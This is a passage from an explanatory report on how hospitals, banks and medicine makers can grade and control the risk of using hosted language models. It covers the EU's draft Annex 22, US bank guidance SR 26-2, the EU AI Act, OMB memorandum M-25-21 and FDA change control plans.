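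Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers have two unappealing options. They can accept failure rates high enough to measure, or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Standards such as DO-178C follow the second option and require disciplined development instead. A deployer of a hosted model cannot rely on that discipline, because it neither controls nor sees how the provider builds the model. For the most critical uses, the deployer can only limit the harm the model can cause, for example by requiring an independent calculation of every dose.

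### Objections to grading by criticality

Small harms can add up. Suppose the hospital sends 20,000 appointment letters a month and 1% are wrong. If one wrong letter in 50 makes a patient miss an urgent cancer appointment, four patients a month will miss one. The FDA's two factors describe a single decision, so neither rises with the number of letters. A hospital should therefore also limit the total harm. If it would accept at most one such missed appointment a month, it would need an error rate of 0.25% or less. Better still, it could treat letters about urgent appointments as a separate use with stricter checks.

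No single hospital can see how many patients a model's errors affect across all the hospitals that use it. If 500 hospitals had the same problem, 2,000 patients a month would miss urgent appointments, and a faulty update could affect all 500 hospitals in the same week. Somebody has to pool the hospitals' reports, and the model's provider or a regulator is best placed to do it.

A tool's use can also expand from minor tasks to critical ones. A clerk with a tool for writing appointment letters might use it to answer patients' replies, including one asking whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a procedure. If the context of use is written down, as in the FDA's second step, auditors can check the outputs against it. The application can also block requests outside that context, though staff might then turn to a public chatbot.

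A use can become more critical even if its purpose stays the same. If busier doctors caught only 30% of seriously flawed drafts, they would sign 140 flawed summaries a month instead of 80, and the model's influence would have grown. The hospital should reassess a use whenever it changes the tool or doctors start to miss more of the planted errors.

The people who own a tool have reasons to rate its risk too low, because a higher rating means more checking. Auditing discharge summaries takes 25 hours of clinicians' time a week, while checking 100 letters at three minutes each takes five hours a month. A manager who wants to save money can argue that the model has little influence because a doctor signs every summary. The scheme is vulnerable to this argument because both ratings depend on judgment. The FDA addresses this by encouraging companies to discuss their ratings with the agency early.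 A hospital could have someone whose budget does not depend on the tool decide the ratings, and treat the model's influence as high until a test with planted errors shows that doctors catch most of them. But rating everything as critical would spread the hospital's reviewers too thinly again.

General chatbots are harder to rate. Someone who asks how many paracetamol tablets are safe in a day might be writing a novel, caring for a sick child or worrying about tablets they have already taken. The provider usually cannot tell what the person will do with the answer or whether they will also ask a pharmacist, so it cannot rate the consequence of an error or the influence of the answer.

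Safety engineering has a partial solution. A manufacturer can have a general-purpose component assessed against IEC 61508 without knowing every machine that will contain it, and whoever builds the machine decides whether the component is good enough. Similarly, a model's provider could publish error rates for particular tasks, and a hospital could check whether they are low enough for its own uses. But when a member of the public consults a chatbot directly, there is no deployer to make that judgment.

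The provider can grade the risk of questions by topic, and treat every question about doses as if someone will act on the answer. This crude method makes the chatbot more cautious than it needs to be with a novelist who asks about doses. It can also miss a dangerous question that looks harmless, such as a request to convert teaspoons to millilitres from a parent who is measuring out a child's medicine.

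## How regulators apply the principle to language models

Most regulators agree that riskier uses of AI need more scrutiny, but they treat language models very differently:

| Rule | Treatment of language models | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines | Bars them from critical uses | Inspectors would apply it once it is final | Draft; final text expected by the end of the year |
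| US banking guidance SR 26-2 | Leaves them out | Not binding | In effect since April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Allows them, with continuing duties for high-risk uses | Law, with fines | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Allows them, with minimum practices for high-impact uses | Binding on federal agencies | Agencies' deadline to comply passed in April 2026 |
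| FDA change control plans for medical devices | Allow approval of some changes in advance | Optional, but binding on a manufacturer whose plan the FDA has authorised | Available |

### Exclusion: the EU's draft rules for making medicines

Medicine makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors use the EU's GMP guidelines to judge whether they comply. In July 2025 European regulators published a draft addition to these guidelines on AI, called Annex 22. For critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that are static (their parameters stay fixed during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs). It says generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", but would allow them in other work if qualified people checked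 that the output was suitable. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that companies outside Europe would also have to follow the annex if they export to the EU.

The draft sets demanding conditions for the models it permits. Drapeau argues that users of a hosted language model could not meet several of them even if regulators lifted the ban:

| Condition for permitted models | Could the deployer of a hosted language model meet it? |
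|---|---|
| Performance at least as good as the process it replaces | Yes, if the deployer has measured that process |
| Test cases that played no part in training | Hard to prove, because the provider rarely discloses its training data |
| A record of the features that led to each decision | No, because the model's own explanation may be false |
| A confidence score, so that doubtful cases can go to a person | Only partly, because a model can be confidently wrong |
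| Control over changes to the model | Only if the provider announces changes and lets the deployer delay them |
| Monitoring for drift in the inputs | Yes, because the deployer can see its own inputs |

The second condition is easier to meet than Drapeau suggests. A manufacturer could test the model on records written after its training ended, although the training data might still contain similar documents.

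The first condition requires a lot of measurement. To meet it, the hypothetical hospital would need to know the error rate for summaries that doctors write without the tool. Suppose reviewers checked 400 of these and 400 of the model's drafts, and found eight serious errors in each group. The model's true error rate could still be almost two percentage points higher than the doctors'. To narrow that margin to half a point, reviewers would have to check about 6,000 of each. Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate.

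The draft also lets a manufacturer test a permitted model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. For critical processes, people may have to review every output.

Reviewing outputs one by one can still miss a pattern. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a company that used an AI tool to rate the severity of its manufacturing deviations, which are departures from the approved process. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved them all. But when the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one packaging site had never received a rating above medium, although some of its deviations should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that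 made sterile products, and it gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

The consultation on the draft drew about 1,300 comments. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *Good manufacturing practice*, the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. On 30 June 2026 the agency held an open workshop with outside experts, and the group drafting the annex met privately the next day to review the experts' submissions. The agency asked how well guardrails (controls around a model) can detect invented data, and how they can keep working when the underlying model changes. It also asked how manufacturers can see changes and carry out independent audits when a cloud company runs the model, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

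Drapeau thinks regulators would not have held such a workshop unless they were prepared to reconsider the ban, but the agency has not said that it is. As of 4 November 2026, the annex was still a draft, and the agency expected to finish it by the end of the year.

### Whether determinism is a good stand-in for reliability

When a model is deterministic, an investigator can reproduce a disputed output exactly, and a deployer can detect a changed model by resending an old input and comparing the outputs. A test result also remains valid for that exact input as long as the system stays the same. But a hospital almost never sees exactly the same notes twice, so it needs to know how often the model is right about new patients.

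Suppose two systems each choose one word for the severity of a patient's valve disease, and both are wrong 2% of the time. The first is deterministic and always gets the same 200 of 10,000 patients wrong. The second varies, with a 2% chance of error for every patient on every run. An audit of 400 answers would find about eight errors in either case. If the hospital ran each system three times and took the majority answer, the first would still get 200 patients wrong, while the second would get only about 12 wrong, so in this example the variable system is easier to make safe. Real language models fall somewhere in between, because some of their errors recur on every run.

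A company could also make a language model deterministic by running an open model on its own machines, always taking the most probable token and using software that removes the effects of batching. The model would still make mistakes, and the draft annex would still bar it by name. A ban might be justified because language models invent facts or because nobody can explain their answers, but neither objection is about non-determinism.

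Medicine makers already depend on processes whose results vary. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* compares probabilistic AI with visual inspection, where people checking for defects do not always agree. Drapeau's example is laboratory tests that use living cells. Manufacturers measure how much the results vary, set limits and keep checking that the process stays within them. A hospital can measure, limit and monitor a model's error rate in the same way.

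Requiring a model to be static is much more useful for assuring accuracy over time than requiring it to be deterministic. An audit loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model, even if both versions are deterministic.

Drapeau proposes that manufacturers approve one person to use one version of a system for one task, and reassess the approval if any of these changes. Reviewers would have to show that they can catch specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This is better than general AI training, and the planted errors described earlier could serve as the test. However, the approval depends on knowing which version is running, which the user of a hosted model may be unable to verify.

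Manufacturers will remain responsible for what they approve, whatever the final annex allows. According to Drapeau, the FDA sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### A gap: US guidance on banks' models

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance for US banks on managing the risks of their models. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

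The new guidance ties a bank's effort to each model's "materiality", which depends on the model's exposure (how much its output affects the business) and its purpose. A model that sets loan terms across a large portfolio would deserve rigorous testing. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. Monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. A bank should also compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, such as how many borrowers defaulted.

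The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks validate and monitor vendors' models even when vendors withhold their code, data and methods. Much of this advice would suit a hosted language model, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce text) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but not a language model that summarises them, even if a misleading summary causes a loan officer to refuse someone a loan. The technology determines which rules apply, although the harm to the applicant could be the same.

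The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Bankers disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the guidance leaves banks to work out many of the risks of AI themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing expectations for risk management still apply. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

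Other laws still apply. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* gives the example of Regulation B, under which a bank that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons. If a language model's output contributed to the refusal and nobody can find out why the model produced it, the bank may be unable to give the true reasons. The bank could avoid this problem by using the model only to copy facts from the application, which staff can check, and making the decision with rules that people can read.

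In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, does not list the request.

The OCC partly filled the gap for its own examiners in November, when it published a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI following an executive order. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from a failure increases. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance,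 and may adapt their checks to non-determinism and to models that a third party keeps updating.

This is good advice for a bank that rents its model, but the framework creates no expectations for banks. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group similarly published optional questions and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

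Rules on suppliers may matter more to these banks than rules on models. Federal regulators have proposed new guidance on managing third-party risk and extended the comment period to 16 December (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). This guidance would not be binding either, but a bank could use its contract with a supplier to obtain what it cannot get by inspecting the model, such as notice of changes and permission to run its own tests.

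### Continuing duties: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use. Its high-risk class includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who gets public benefits or sort emergency patients by urgency. It also includes AI in certain products that need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A language model that assesses loan applicants could therefore be high-risk in the EU, while US guidance on banks' models excludes it. The hospital's drafting tool would probably not be high-risk if it only summarised notes, but it might be if it recommended treatment and so counted as a medical device.

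Most of the duties fall on the company that develops the finished system and puts it on the market, such as the vendor of a drafting tool. The Act calls this company the "provider", even if another company runs the underlying model. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the vendor must state the accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no numerical minimum. Under Article 72, the vendor must keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release.

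Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding it and staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system has become dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authorities. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

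A deployer can do most of this without seeing inside the model. It can audit outputs, keep logs, train its reviewers and stop using a system that goes wrong. Under the Act's right to an explanation, a person seriously affected by a decision can, in many high-risk uses, ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer does not have to explain the model's internal calculations, but it does need to know why it made its own decision.

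The vendor has a harder task if it builds its product on another company's model, because it must promise consistent accuracy from a component that the other company can change. The Act helps somewhat by requiring companies that supply general-purpose models to give vendors documentation of the models' abilities and limits. It also requires component suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. Neither requirement lets the vendor verify for itself that the model has stayed the same. A hospital that built its own high-risk application on a hosted model and used it under its own name would also take on the vendor's duties.

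These high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit assessment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Many systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor whose system uses a hosted model might not know that such a change had happened.

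### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

The US government set similar duties for its own agencies in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget, calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and train its operators. They must provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and keep monitoring for changes in the system's performance and the conditions of its use. They had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop a use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

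Under the memorandum, an agency that cannot get a system's code, parameters or data, as can happen with a hosted model, must test the system in another way, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers. The hypothetical hospital's reference questions and audits would fit this approach well. If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, it would have to decide whether a draft that a doctor edits is a "principal basis" for later treatment. The hospital might reasonably decide that the draft is not if doctors check every one, but that answer would be harder to defend if they often signed drafts unread.

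### Approval in advance: the FDA's change control plans

Normally, the maker of a medical device needs new approval from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, recommends three parts:

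1. A description of the planned changes, which should be specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results each change must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

For example, a company might sell software that uses a language model to read patients' notes and warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its plan could let the company switch to a newer pinned version of the model only if the software still detected at least 90% of sepsis cases in a fixed set of records, raised no more false alarms than before and did no worse for older patients. Otherwise, the company would keep the old version.

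The method suits a company that controls what its updates change and when, including one that runs an open model on its own machines. If another company hosts the model, the manufacturer needs a pinned version, notice of any replacement and enough time to test it. Even then, the manufacturer may struggle to describe a future model specifically enough for the FDA to authorise the change. If the provider retires the old version and the new one fails the tests, the manufacturer may have to find another model or withdraw the product while it seeks new approval.

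An authorised plan does not protect a manufacturer against changes that the model's provider makes without notice. Change detection could reveal such a change sooner, but the manufacturer would already have departed from its plan. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a plan should therefore choose a model whose changes it can delay, even if a provider that updates without notice offers a more accurate one.
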